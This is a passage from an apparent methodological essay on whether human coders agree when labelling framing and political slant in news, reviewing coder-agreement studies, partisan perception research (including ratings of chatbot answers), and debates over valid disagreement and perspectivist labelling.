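The results only partly support Card and colleagues' view that much of the variation among their coders is valid. If clearer guidelines and more practice raised agreement, some of the earlier disagreement probably came from confusion. But a clearer guideline can also rule out a reasonable reading. A rule that pressure on schools always counts as "economic" would have brought the two coders closer together on the editorial, even if neither had misread it. Alpha could rise with training because coders make fewer mistakes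 or because they follow more conventions, and we can't tell which from the labels alone.

### Other corpora, other tasks

Researchers have since tried shorter texts, narrower frames and coders from different countries. *Framing the News* (Alonso del Barrio and Gatica-Perez, 2023) covers headlines about opponents of Covid-19 vaccination from newspapers in five European countries. *Uncovering Temporal Framing in the News* (Mahmoud, Solopova and colleagues, 2026) identifies persuasive uses of time, such as urgency and nostalgia, in English and German articles. Daffara and colleagues applied the fifteen categories to Brazilian news. *Towards A Reliable Ground-Truth For Biased Language Detection* (Spinde, Krieger and Plank, 2021) reports judgments of whether a sentence's wording is biased, which is closer to slant.

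| Corpus | Task | Coders | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frermann and colleagues | Thirteen yes/no questions about each article | Four, trained | 0.52 |
| Alonso del Barrio and Gatica-Perez | Main frame of a headline, from five frames or none | Two researchers | 0.58 before discussion, 0.66 after |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Eight temporal frames, each present or absent in a sentence | Three for English, four for German | 0.49 in English, 0.59 in German |
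| Daffara and colleagues | Primary frame of an article, from fifteen categories | Two master's students | 0.78 after discussion |
| Spinde and colleagues | Whether a sentence is biased | Crowd workers on two platforms | 0.10 and 0.14 |
| Spinde and colleagues | Whether a sentence is biased | Two trained experts | 0.42 |

The figures are alphas, except that Alonso del Barrio and Gatica-Perez do not name their statistic.

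The score of 0.78 is the highest in the table and the hardest to compare with the others. The same two students coded all 300 articles over four weekly rounds and discussed the difficult cases after each round. Daffara and colleagues concede that, at worst, a fixed pair who keep discussing the guidelines could be adapting to each other. The students also tended to default to general categories. They used six of the fifteen categories fewer than twenty times each and never used "cultural identity". They agreed most on "other", which they used for personal stories that fitted no other category, and least on "capacity and resources" and "quality of life".

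One student was Brazilian and the other Portuguese, and Daffara and colleagues expected this to affect their readings. One article reported that an increase in *bolsas* (scholarships) from two Brazilian research agencies would soon be announced. The Brazilian student, who knew that access to scholarships was a major issue in Brazil, labelled the article "policy prescription and evaluation". The Portuguese student connected the word with *bolsa de valores*, the stock exchange, and chose "economic".

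Daffara and colleagues present this as a difference in perspective and keep both labels. It looks more like a misunderstanding, since the article was not about the stock exchange. "Economic" might still be defensible for an article about student funding, but not for the student's reason. In a dataset that records only the two labels, this case would look the same as a disagreement between two people who both understood the article.

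In the headline study, Alonso del Barrio and Gatica-Perez examined the coders' disagreements on the first 50 headlines and found both some slight misunderstandings of the definitions and some headlines for which both coders had valid arguments. After a second round of 50, the coders divided the full set of 1,786 headlines between them, so nobody measured how often they would have disagreed on the rest.

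The coders later reviewed headlines for which a language model had chosen a different frame from theirs. They weren't told where the proposed labels came from, and they accepted enough of them to raise their agreement with the model from 49 to 76 percent. People may be more lenient when they approve a label than when they choose one, but some of the original disagreement still seems to have come from the rule that a headline has only one main frame.

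Mahmoud and colleagues asked coders to separate persuasive uses of time from plain reporting. For example, "Inflation rose by 2% in 2024" states a fact about a date, but a sentence saying that inflation has risen for years, "signaling policy failure", uses time to make an argument. Coders could not agree whether the persuasion in quotations belonged to the journalist or the person speaking, so the team told them to ignore quoted and indirect speech.

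That probably made the coding more consistent, but it excluded selective quotation, one of the main ways to slant a report. If the tenants' organiser in the evictions report said that the city had only weeks left to act, coders following the revised rule would record no urgency, even though the reporter chose both the speaker and the quotation.

### Crowds and experts on biased wording

Spinde and colleagues began with 1,700 sentences that crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk had already judged for bias, with an alpha of 0.101. They gave 100 of the sentences to workers on Prolific, another crowdsourcing platform, and alpha was 0.144. They suspected that crowd workers lacked the time and background for the task, so they wrote detailed instructions and had two people who work on media bias label 1,700 sentences. Alpha rose to 0.419.

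Spinde and colleagues conclude that training improves the data. It may well do so, but the two experts also worked in the same field, so some of the gain may come from a shared outlook. Even the experts' alpha is far below Krippendorff's lower threshold of 0.667, and Spinde and colleagues report that no available dataset came near that threshold.

### Easier and harder judgments

The texts, coders and statistics vary so much that small differences in agreement between corpora mean little. Comparisons within one study are safer, and they suggest that coders agree better on whether a text contains a certain kind of framing than on which frame it is or where it occurs. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, alpha for whether a sentence contained any temporal framing was 0.61 in English and 0.72 in German, well above the averages for individual frames. Those averages rose to 0.58 and 0.69 when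 the researchers counted only whether each coder had found a frame anywhere in the article. A monitor whose labels for whole articles match people's may therefore still highlight sentences that those people would not have chosen.

It is harder to say which frames coders can easily agree on. The German coders' agreement was 0.77 on "primacy", which treats something as important because it came first, but only 0.30 on "recency", which treats something as important because it is the newest. The English coders used the same definitions, and their agreement was 0.51 on primacy and 0.47 on recency.

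Slant depends heavily on what a text praises and whom it blames, and coders seem to find these harder to judge than the text's subject. Matthes and Kohring report a check in which coders from twelve countries read the same two articles about biotechnology. Percentage agreement, adjusted for the number of categories, was 0.82 for the types of risk and benefit, 0.70 for positive evaluations, and 0.68 for negative ones. Two articles are too few to settle much, but the climate study had a similar result.

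Frermann and colleagues also asked coders to decide whether each article presented anyone as a hero, a villain or a victim, based on the article's explicit portrayal and not their own opinions. Alpha was 0.40, compared with 0.52 for the frame questions. When at least two coders found the same role in an article, they named exactly the same person or group only 41 percent of the time. Some of the mismatches were probably different names for the same thing, but others may have been real disagreements. In the evictions report, one coder might name the landlord as the villain, another might name the council that let rents rise for years, and a third might name nobody.

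## Do coders with different politics see different slant?

Coders with different politics sometimes see different slant, but the gap is smaller and less consistent than public arguments about media bias might suggest. It is widest when committed partisans judge how fairly the news has treated their own side, and small or absent when ordinary people answer narrow questions about typical political texts.

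If left-leaning coders see one kind of slant and right-leaning coders see another, the gold labels used to test a monitor depend on whom the team hired. Hiring more coders gives a steadier average when they disagree at random, but hiring more with the same mix of politics doesn't solve this problem.

### One set of broadcasts, two opposite complaints

In September 1982, after the Israeli army moved into West Beirut, Christian militiamen massacred civilians in the refugee camps of Sabra and Chatilla. Over the following days, American television news covered the question of Israel's responsibility at length. *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (Vallone, Ross and Lepper, 1985) reports a study in which 144 Stanford students watched 36 minutes of this coverage. Of these students, 68 described themselves as generally pro-Israeli, 27 as generally pro-Arab, and 49 as neutral or mixed.

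| Students' average answers | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel, from 1 (biased against) to 9 (biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| Share of references to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| Share of references to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Share of neutral viewers who would turn more negative towards Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

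A score of 5 on the first question meant the coverage was fair and impartial, so each side thought the same broadcasts favoured the other side. Researchers now call this the hostile media effect.

Vallone and colleagues proposed two mechanisms. In the first, partisans agree about what a programme contained but disagree about what a fair one would have contained. Someone who is sure that one side is almost entirely right will find an even-handed report unfair, much as the tenants' organiser might object to the bare report on the rent cap. In the second, partisans perceive or remember different content. The second and third rows of the table support this, since both groups had watched the same tape. When the researchers controlled for the content that students thought they had seen, the two sides still disagreed about the programme's fairness, so both mechanisms seem to have contributed.

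A codebook could reduce the second problem by having coders mark each reference as they come to it instead of relying on memory. It would help less with the first, because coders cannot learn what a report should have included by reading it more closely.

Choosing better-informed coders might not help either. In both partisan groups, students who said they knew more about the conflict saw more bias against their side, with correlations of 0.31 for pro-Israeli students and 0.41 for pro-Arab students. But these students also tended to be more emotionally involved, so the effects of knowledge and emotional involvement are hard to separate.

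The neutral students' answers were closer to those of the pro-Israeli group on every question. Vallone and colleagues caution against concluding from this that the pro-Israeli students were right. American opinion generally favoured Israel, so students who called themselves neutral may have leaned that way without realising it. The more knowledgeable neutrals gave ratings about midway between the two groups.

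The researchers also sought strong partisans, recruiting members of pro-Israeli and pro-Arab student associations. They had first run pilot studies on a less heated subject, in which supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan read articles about the 1980 presidential election. These readers showed no general tendency to see bias against their own side. Few felt strongly about either candidate, and the election was already over. In a telephone survey of 160 voters just before that election, 66 percent thought the media had been fair, although 89 percent of those who saw bias thought it was against their own candidate.

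None of these people were trained coders, and the students gave overall impressions without a codebook. Still, their answers suggest a problem with any codebook that asks only whether a text is slanted. Most of the partisans on both sides would presumably have answered yes, and their answers would have counted as matches in an agreement score even though they saw slant in opposite directions.

### Judges of ordinary political news

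In *Fair and Balanced?*, Budak, Goel and Rao (2016) found hardly any partisan difference in a much larger and more typical sample of news. They recruited 749 judges through Mechanical Turk to read 10,502 political articles published in 2013 by fifteen American outlets, from the left-wing blog *Daily Kos* to the right-wing *Breitbart*. Judges rated whether each article was generally positive, neutral or negative towards members of the Democratic Party and, separately, towards members of the Republican Party.

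Two judges read each article, and one of them saw the name of the outlet. They agreed 81 percent of the time, and the judges' ratings did not correlate with their stated party affiliation. Knowing the outlet made little difference.

Much of the 81 percent agreement could be due to chance, because most of the articles were neutral. In *The New York Times*, for example, about 70 percent of news reports were rated neutral, 20 percent left-leaning and 10 percent right-leaning. With those proportions, two coders would agree 54 percent of the time by chance, and 81 percent agreement would give a kappa of about 0.59. That is respectable for this kind of work, but several of the frame studies did as well or better. Budak and colleagues also report that in a preliminary test, reliability was in line with earlier research even among articles that judges thought had a political leaning.

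The absence of a correlation with party is stronger evidence, but it is also limited. It counts against the hostile media effect's prediction that Democrats generally see articles as more right-leaning than Republicans do. The two groups could still have rated the same articles differently. For example, Democrats could have seen more Republican bias than Republicans did in stories about health care and less in stories about guns, with the two differences cancelling out.

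The questions also measured party lean rather than slant. Budak and colleagues acknowledge that an article can advocate a liberal or conservative position without favouring a party. A Democrat and a Republican could therefore agree that the evictions report was neutral towards both parties, and their answers would not record its slant.

### What a party's name adds

Coders also bring beliefs about who is speaking. In *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017) gave ten coders 200 statements each from election manifestos, all about immigration. They attached party names at random and left some statements without a name.

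Coders were more likely to label a statement pro-immigration when it carried the Greens' name. The populist radical right's name also affected the coding, but the paper's abstract and a later summary by other researchers differ on the direction. The names of mainstream centre-left and centre-right parties had no effect. The results suggested that coders relied on the party's name when a statement was ambiguous.

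This is evidence that coders use what they know about parties, not that left-wing and right-wing coders disagree. A socialist and a conservative may both know that the Greens favour immigration, and so both read an unclear sentence from the party as supporting it. This would raise their agreement score.

### Clear sentences and vague ones

van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025), in *Whose truth is it anyway?*, tested the coder's politics and the party's name in one experiment. They recruited about 2,000 people in the Netherlands in May 2022 and another 2,000 in the United States in January 2023. Each person read short statements on four issues and said whether, according to the sentence, the party was in favour, against, or taking no stance. They could also answer "don't know".

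The researchers randomly varied whether people saw a party's real name or only "X". They also randomly varied whether the sentences people read stated a position (specified) or only raised the subject (underspecified). In the American version, the specified sentence on immigration had Republicans saying that immigration "should be made more difficult", while the underspecified one had them saying that "many immigrants are crossing our borders". On taxes, Democrats either called for a wealth tax on the richest Americans or said that the tax system should work differently.

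The study measured how far each coder was from a party politically by comparing where the coder placed themselves on a left–right scale with where experts placed the party. If politics distorted coding, coders far from a party should have misread it more often.

Nearly everyone gave the expected answer on the specified sentences. Across the whole experiment, ideological distance had practically no effect on whether people identified the position correctly. The researchers call the Dutch estimate of 0.002 negligible, and they found no effect in the United States.

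Van der Velden and colleagues used two rules to score answers for the underspecified sentences. Under the strict rule, "no stance" is correct because the sentence does not give one. The more lenient rule, which they added after planning the study, accepts both "in favour" and "against" for three of the four issues, because a reader can reasonably infer a position from context.

Most people inferred a stance. The exception was the sentence about immigrants crossing the border, which people tended to read as taking no stance when "X" replaced the party's name. When the party was named, they read a stance into the same words.

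Politics made some difference to how respondents coded these vaguer sentences, but not consistently. Under the strict rule, Dutch respondents far from the party did about ten percentage points better than those close to it. Under the lenient rule, Americans far from the party did about five points worse than those close to it. The researchers also tried three other measures of politics, including whether respondents had voted for the party, and again found no ideological bias. In their abstract, they warn that ideology and knowledge can interfere with coders' judgment, which makes the effect of ideology sound stronger than it was in these results.

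Results for political knowledge were also mixed. In the Netherlands, more knowledgeable people were more likely to match the expected answers, while in the United States less knowledgeable people were. The strict rule may explain the US result. Someone who knows the Republican position on immigration can more easily guess what a Republican means by mentioning the border, but the rule counts that guess as a mistake.

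Hiding the party's name did not change the effect of ideology, perhaps because that effect was already so small. But in an unplanned analysis, vague wording lowered the chance of a correct answer by about 45 percentage points when people saw the party's name and by only about 30 when they didn't. Still, 80 percent of people read a stance into a vague sentence when the name was hidden, compared with 85 percent when it was shown.

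A sentence about a party's position is much simpler than a slanted article. But the construction report resembles the vague sentences more than the clear ones, because it only implies its remedy. Van der Velden and colleagues expect such indirect statements to be the norm in political news. Their experiment therefore gives some reassurance about coding explicit positions, but less about coding slant.

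There is also some evidence of larger differences between coders. *When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue* (2025) covers two labelling projects, one using American images and the other Dutch text. In both, labels differed significantly by coders' gender and political identity on a range of tasks. Statistically significant differences are not necessarily large, but they are a good reason to record coders' gender and politics so that researchers can check for such differences.

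### When both parties see the same lean

The largest comparison of partisans' judgments concerns chatbots. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 24 language models 30 political questions, then had Americans compare pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them. *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (Polarization Research Lab, 2025) reports 180,126 evaluations by 10,007 people.

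Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven.

One question was whether the United States should abolish the death penalty. An Alibaba model argued for abolition, partly because an execution can't be undone. Its answer didn't mention victims' families or the possibility of deterrence, and people rated it as left-leaning. They saw a Google model's answer, which gave strong arguments on both sides, as neutral. The Alibaba model's answer openly takes a position, so its lean is easier to spot than that of a news report slanted only by emphasis.

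Democrats saw the models as leaning towards their own side, whereas a general hostile media effect would have made them see a lean to the right. Perhaps the lean was too obvious to miss, or people feel less threatened by anonymous text than by a television network. The question was also about which side an answer favoured, and a Democrat can think an answer favours Democrats and still consider it fair.

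The parties did differ about how far the models leaned. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later round of the research, which covered models available by late summer 2025. Republicans saw more left-wing slant in every major model than Democrats or independents did, while Democrats saw left-wing slant in three of the five.

Coders who differ only in how slanted they find an answer can end up on opposite sides of a monitor's threshold for flagging it. If Republicans rated an answer −4 on average on the scale from −5 to +5 and Democrats rated it −2, a monitor that flags answers at least three points from zero would flag this one based on the Republicans' ratings but not the Democrats'.

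These are also averages over large groups, and averages can agree even when individuals don't. If 60 percent of Democrats and 75 percent of Republicans thought an answer leaned left, both parties would count as seeing a left lean, though a randomly chosen Democrat and Republican would often disagree.

It probably helped that people did not know which model they were reading, because readers who know a text's source may rate the source's reputation as well as the text. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), participants talked to ChatGPT and then rated its political bias. Without any intervention, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that it was biased against their party. When the researchers tried beforehand to make ChatGPT seem biased against the participant's party, more people on both sides said that it was, and the gap between the parties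 was no longer statistically significant.

### Two camps of coders

Suppose two left-leaning and two right-leaning coders read the same 100 articles and mark each as slanted or not. The left-leaning coders both flag the same 30 articles. The right-leaning coders also agree on 30, but only 10 of these are among the articles the left-leaning coders flagged. So all four coders flag 10 articles, each pair alone flags another 20, and nobody flags the remaining 50.

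| Coders compared | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| The two left-leaning coders | 1.00 |
| The two right-leaning coders | 1.00 |
| One from each camp | 0.05 |
| All four | 0.37 |

On each of the 40 articles that divide the camps, four of the six possible pairs of coders disagree, so observed disagreement across all articles is 0.40 × 4/6, or about 0.267. With 120 "slanted" labels and 280 "not slanted" labels, expected disagreement is about 0.421. Alpha, the last figure, is therefore 1 − 0.267/0.421, or about 0.37.

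A team that hired only the left-leaning pair would report perfect reliability, and so would a team that hired only the right-leaning pair. Each could publish its 30 flagged articles as gold labels. A monitor that exactly reproduced the left-leaning coders' choices would score 100 percent on the first team's labels and 60 percent on the second team's. A monitor that flagged nothing would score 70 percent on either set, so it would do better on the second.

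Hiring coders from both camps would reveal a problem, but an alpha of 0.37 would not show its cause. Four coders with identical politics and a confusing codebook could get the same score. To tell whether the cause is politics or the codebook, the team has to compare agreement within each camp with agreement between the camps. It also has to compare the flags on individual articles, because each camp flags 30 percent of the articles, and a check for a link between politics and the number of flags would find nothing.

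Hiring coders with different politics doesn't make the gold labels balanced either. If the team added a third left-leaning coder who agreed with the first two, a majority vote would exactly reproduce the left-leaning coders' list. The 20 articles that only the right-leaning coders flagged would all count as unslanted.

Real camps are unlikely to be this tidy, and the results from Budak and colleagues and van der Velden and colleagues suggest that they often hardly exist. But a team of coders could quite plausibly come from one camp. Van der Velden and colleagues point out that gold labels often come from a handful of coders who study or work at universities. Crowd workers tend to be younger and more liberal than the general public, so hiring more coders online may not balance the team.

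### Panels with a seat for each side

Some organisations that rate the news deliberately mix coders with different politics. Ad Fontes Media, an American company that publishes a chart of news outlets' reliability and bias, has at least three analysts rate each article. Each panel has equal numbers of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning analysts, according to *Content Analysis Methodology Paper* (Otero, Heldebrandt and colleagues, 2026). The company classifies analysts by how they describe their own politics, their positions on 23 topics such as gun rights and taxes, and where their colleagues think they belong.

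The analysts score bias from −42 on the left to +42 on the right. They read and score an article separately, and then a facilitator shows everyone the scores. If the scores are within eight points of one another, the company averages them. If not, the analysts explain their reasoning and may change their scores. If they still disagree, the article goes to a second panel.

Discussion can reveal what one reader missed. A right-leaning analyst might point out that the evictions report gives builders a single sentence, and a left-leaning analyst might notice that the construction report gives tenants no more than that. Analysts also have to write down their reasons and cite the text, so others can see what persuaded them.

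However, as with any coders who discuss their disagreements, the final scores make the analysts' first readings look more alike than they were. The discussion can also change the result. Suppose the left-leaning analyst gives the evictions report −2, the centrist −6 and the right-leaning analyst −14. If the right-leaning analyst moves to −10 after discussion, the scores are within eight points of each other and average −6. If the left-leaning analyst moves to −6 instead, the scores are also within eight points, but they average about −8.7. The figure the company publishes therefore depends on which analyst moves, and an analyst may move because a colleague has a better argument or is more forceful.

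Averaging can hide disagreement even when the analysts don't discuss their scores. If the left-leaning analyst scores an article +3, the centrist 0 and the right-leaning analyst −3, the average is 0, the same as if all three had found it balanced. But the two partisans would each see a mild slant towards the other side, as Vallone's students did.

Otero and colleagues say that analysts' scores are generally quite close whatever their politics, with a standard deviation of about three points between analysts. Part of that closeness may come from training. New analysts complete 30 to 35 hours of training and start contributing scores only once they rarely give outlying ones. That is a normal way to teach a codebook, but it also filters out people who persistently see slant differently. A better test would compare the average scores that left-leaning and right-leaning analysts gave the same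 articles before any discussion.

The company's definition of bias probably makes agreement easier too. Its scale is set by the positions of current American elected officials, so analysts mainly judge where an article belongs in party politics. AllSides (2024), another American company that rates news outlets, found similar agreement when it asked members of the public to rate articles without discussing them or seeing the outlet's name. Every group of respondents, from left to right, rated the online magazine *Slate* as left on average.

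People can also give the same rating for different reasons. A panel of two left-leaning, two centrist and two right-leaning reviewers assessed *The Bulwark* for AllSides. Four rated it "left" and two "lean left". One left-leaning and one centrist reviewer gave the milder rating, so the two left-leaning reviewers disagreed with each other. A left-leaning reviewer thought one article about American security strategy arguably played down the effect of mass migration on European culture, while a right-leaning reviewer objected that it contained no right-leaning perspectives. A record of only the final rating would omit these different reasons.

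A panel balanced by party can still be unbalanced in other ways. Half of Ad Fontes's analysts have completed a graduate degree, and many have worked as journalists, teachers or librarians. For the rent cap, whether an analyst rents a flat or lets one out might matter more than their party, and a panel of one Democrat, one centrist and one Republican could easily consist of three homeowners.

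## Is there a correct answer about slant for coders to miss?

Some questions about slant have correct answers that a coder can miss, such as whether a report quotes any builders. But the correct answer to whether the report is slanted depends on the standard of balance, and people dispute which standard to use. So when two coders disagree about the evictions report, one of them may have made a mistake, or they may have been using slightly different standards.

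### Why coders disagree

In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of how computer scientists handle disagreement among coders, Xu and Jurgens (2026) trace the disagreement to the text, the task or the coder. In *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!*, Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) separate texts that lack information a reader needs from clear texts that people judge by different standards. Their example of a clear text is "I hate boomers", which everyone understands, though people disagree about whether boomers can be targets of hate speech.

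For slant, five causes matter most:

| Cause | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | A coder skims the evictions report and misses the builders' sentence | More time, or a second reading |
| Vague codebook | No rule covers a remedy that a report only implies | A clearer rule |
| Missing context | A coder does not know that the builder in the construction report is also a large landlord | Supplying the fact |
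| Several possible readings | The construction report could imply dropping the cap or only loosening it | A rule can select one reading |
| Different standards of balance | One coder wants equal space for both sides, another wants space to follow the evidence | A rule can impose one standard |

Coders are often inconsistent. Xu and Jurgens cite a finding by Abercrombie and colleagues that people gave inconsistent answers about 25 percent of the time across four language tasks. Some of this is probably carelessness, but a coder who finds a text borderline may also answer differently on different days. Having coders relabel some articles a few weeks later helps separate mistakes from settled views, because a coder who keeps giving the same answer probably holds that view.

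Training and a better codebook can greatly reduce disagreement from the first three causes. Nakamura and colleagues, for instance, found that clarifying an underspecified codebook substantially reduced disagreement. Training and rules can also make coders agree in the last two cases, but as with the *Denver Post* editorial on immigration, that agreement doesn't show that anyone had misread the text.

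The share of each kind of disagreement probably varies with the task. According to Xu and Jurgens, Sandri and colleagues sorted disagreements about offensive language into sloppiness, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity, and found that subjectivity was the main cause. Slant may be similar, since it also requires a judgment about what is acceptable, but we can't assume the same finding holds. The answer can also be clear for one question about an article and unclear for another. Coders will rarely disagree about whether the evictions report quotes a tenants' organiser, but they may well disagree about whether it should also have quoted a builder.

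### Agreement, disagreement and truth

Van der Velden and colleagues found almost no effect of coders' ideology in their experiments. They also propose a scheme for interpreting agreement, based on whether there is a single correct answer and whether the coders agree.

| | Coders agree | Coders disagree |
|---|---|---|
| A shared correct answer | Valid agreement | Error or bias |
| No shared correct answer | Agreement from a one-sided sample | Valid disagreement |

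Error means coders misunderstood the task or applied the rules inconsistently, while bias means something such as ideology pushed their answers in a consistent direction. The same cell also covers coders who agree but are wrong. The two left-leaning coders in the earlier example agreed, but the sample was one-sided because nobody from the other camp took part.

The scheme helps correct the habit of treating all agreement as truth and all disagreement as error. It is harder to use as a test, because a team can count how often its coders agree but can't tell from the labels which row of the table it is in. Van der Velden and colleagues describe the correct answer as one that researchers have either assumed or established, but a team that merely assumes a correct answer turns every disagreement into an error without learning anything about its coders.

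Whether there is a correct answer can also change from one sentence to the next. In an experiment by van der Velden and colleagues, the specified sentences gave coders a position to identify correctly, while the vague ones left them to infer it. The researchers think coders' perspectives matter in the vague cases. A news report usually contains both kinds of sentence, so a single label for the whole report can mix errors with valid disagreements.

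### When the text itself divides people

In *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement*, Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues (2023) make the fullest case for valid disagreement. They argue that some texts support more than one label, so coders who disagree are recording something true about the text. They describe three ways this happens.

Ambiguity comes from too little information. During the 2020 American election campaign, the columnist Thomas Friedman tweeted, "Trump's going to get re-elected, isn't he?" The tweet starts as a prediction that Trump will win, but the question at the end casts doubt on it, so coders could reasonably disagree about what Friedman was predicting.

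Polysemy comes from too much information, when a text has several meanings at once. Baden and colleagues ask whether the slogan "It's the economy, stupid" is about economics, politics or both, and suggest its point may be that the two can't be separated. A coder who has to choose one topic will lose part of the meaning.

Coders can disagree because the coding scheme has interchangeable categories. The politician Stacey Abrams tweeted that Trump "will likely not win", which coders could record as a likely defeat or an unlikely victory. The two labels mean the same thing, but choosing different ones counts as a disagreement. Similarly, one coder could record that the evictions report favours tenants and another that it disfavours landlords.

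The three can also combine. The economist Paul Krugman predicted that it would be "almost impossible" for Trump to win re-election "legitimately". Baden and colleagues count at least five defensible ways to code this prediction, using only two variables, the outcome and its probability. One difficulty is that winning illegitimately could mean spreading disinformation, which might still produce a legal victory, or committing fraud.

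Researchers usually respond to such cases by narrowing the rules until coders agree. Baden and colleagues accept that this can be justified if researchers explain what they did, but they think it often makes coding more reliable and less valid. One common rule is to code only what a text states openly. In an earlier study of online comments that alluded to conspiracy theories, such a rule would have excluded most of the material, because only a tiny fraction of the comments made the allusion unambiguously. It could exclude just as much slanted framing, which works largely through emphasis and implication.

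Not every disagreement is valid, however. Baden and colleagues say that valid disagreement is replicable, meaning the same texts divide coders in the same way whoever the coders are. They therefore recommend having many people code the same texts and measuring how much of the disagreement depends on the text. Researchers could then subtract that part before calculating reliability.

This test can rule out random slips, but it doesn't prove that both answers are defensible. A headline with a confusing double negative might mislead 40 percent of any group of coders, and the split would replicate even though the 40 percent had misread the headline. Subtracting such disagreements would make poor coding look reliable. Baden and colleagues also recommend reading the disputed cases to decide whether each answer is valid. This seems essential, but someone has to judge what counts as valid.

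The test also fits only some disagreements about slant. Vallone and colleagues' pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students disagreed about the same broadcasts because they supported different sides. Coders from only one side would have disagreed little, so a test for splits that appear "regardless of the identity of coders" could miss the disagreement between sides or classify it as coder bias. Baden and colleagues suggest using coders from different groups to learn how cultural context affects the results, but their argument is mainly about texts with several meanings. People can disagree about slant even when they agree about what a report means.

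### Four things "slanted" could describe

Whether a coder can be wrong about slant depends on what the label is supposed to record. It could record at least four things: features of the text, the writer's intent, the effect on readers, or the text's distance from a balanced account.

Questions about the features of a text can have very stable answers. In the evictions report, the terms of the cap come in the fourth paragraph and builders' objections get one sentence. Anyone can check this, and a coder who counts three sentences is wrong. But someone still has to decide which features amount to slant. The bare report gives no space to either tenants or builders, and the tenants' organiser still thinks it favours landlords. A list of features won't settle that complaint, because the complaint is about something the report left out.

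The reporter on the evictions story either meant to help tenants or didn't, but the story is poor evidence of which. A reporter who happened to meet the family first could write exactly the same words as one who spent a week looking for the saddest case, and no coder or monitor that reads only the article could tell which of them wrote it. Baden and colleagues also reject intent as a target, because researchers often want to record meanings that an author never considered or would deny. Intent might matter to an editor deciding whether to discipline a reporter, but Entman's work on unintended slant suggests that a report can be slanted without it.

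**The effect on readers.** A researcher could randomly assign 3,000 residents to read one of the three reports and then ask whether they support the cap. Suppose 50 percent support it after the bare report, 58 percent after the evictions report and 45 percent after the construction report. Another researcher with a similar sample should get similar results, so this question also has a stable answer, but only for those readers at that time. Landlords might not change their minds, and in a city where everyone already knew about the evictions, the evictions report might make no difference.

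An effect is not necessarily a slant, either. If most residents didn't know how many evictions there had been, a fair report that included the figure might also raise support for the cap. Comparing it with the bare report doesn't solve this, because that treats the bare report as neutral. Kang and colleagues make a related distinction between how news producers frame politicians and how audiences interpret that framing. A reliable study of the framing may reveal little about how audiences interpret it.

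**Distance from a balanced account** is probably closest to what people mean when they complain that a report is slanted. Suppose a fourth report on the rent cap has eleven paragraphs of argument, seven in favour of the cap and four against. An editor who thinks coverage should reflect the council's 7 to 4 vote would call it balanced. An editor who wants equal space for both sides would say it favours tenants. An editor who wants each side's space to depend on the evidence would first need to know what research on rent caps has found, and might then see a tilt in either direction.

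All three editors can count the paragraphs correctly and still disagree about whether the report is slanted. Once a team adopts the equal-space standard, the report favours tenants, and a coder who calls it balanced has made a mistake. But coders cannot work out which standard to use by reading the report more carefully, and someone who rejects the team's standard has little reason to accept the label.

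This problem affects comparisons less. The three editors would probably agree that the evictions report is more favourable to tenants than the construction report, because they disagree only about where the midpoint lies. Coders might therefore rank some reports correctly even if they can't say which ones are slanted. Ranking is harder when one report omits a relevant fact and another uses loaded words, since people may disagree about which matters more.

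### One label or several

Krippendorff, whose alpha is the usual measure of agreement, did not think coders find meanings already present in a text. Krippendorff (2004), in *Measuring the Reliability of Qualitative Text Analysis Data*, calls it "a major epistemological mistake" to treat meaning as built into a text, with no reader needed to supply it. In the introduction to his textbook on content analysis, he complains that earlier researchers had treated content as contained in messages, which settled the problem of multiple interpretations "by fiat".

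He did not conclude that all readings are equally good. Newspaper readers may apply their own worldviews to what they read, he says, but researchers have to explain how they reach their judgments so that critics can replicate them, even when a text has multiple interpretations. On this view, a coder can fail to follow a codebook but can't overlook a slant that exists independently of readers, because there is no such slant. An obvious limit to the argument is that a text's physical features don't depend on who reads it. Builders get one sentence in the evictions report whoever the reader is, though readers may disagree about what that brevity means.

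Perspectivists, researchers who want to keep different coders' labels instead of reducing them to one, differ on whether there is a correct answer. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), a paper on judgments of political images, distinguishes a weak version, in which there is a correct answer that some coders come closer to, from a strong version, in which several answers can be valid and correctness is relative to a group. Khurana and colleagues instead use "weak" for researchers who consider several perspectives only during labelling, and "strong" for those who also include them in a model's output. A team could include them in the output just to learn how different people react, without believing that truth varies between groups.

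The strong version of perspectivism in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* applies to evaluative questions, where it treats the spread of answers as worth studying. It does not deny that factual questions have correct answers. Slant is partly factual and partly evaluative. Soft labels record the spread of coders' answers, so if tenants and landlords consistently disagree about the evictions report, the labels preserve that disagreement. A majority vote can remove a minority's view altogether, which is one of perspectivists' main objections to it.

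But keeping every label also keeps the mistaken ones. If three coders in ten call the bare report slanted, they may judge balance as the tenants' organiser does, or they may have skimmed the report. Khurana and colleagues say that researchers need ways to separate errors from differences in perspective. Making correctness relative to groups is also difficult because people belong to many groups. A conservative tenant might side with conservatives or with tenants, and Xu and Jurgens warn that group membership does not reliably predict how an individual will label a text.

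Defenders of a single label can reply that a study needs to measure one thing. Van der Velden and colleagues, who are sympathetic to valid disagreement, accept this for some research. They say a study comparing the slant of different news outlets needs a consistent measurement, which could mean choosing one definition and training coders thoroughly to apply it. Otherwise a difference between two newspapers might only reflect differences between their coders. They think a single correct answer is a problem for research on how audiences understand the news, because differences between readers are part of what that research tries to explain. The defenders' argument also applies to newsroom rules, since reporters can't follow a rule whose meaning depends on which editor reads their work.

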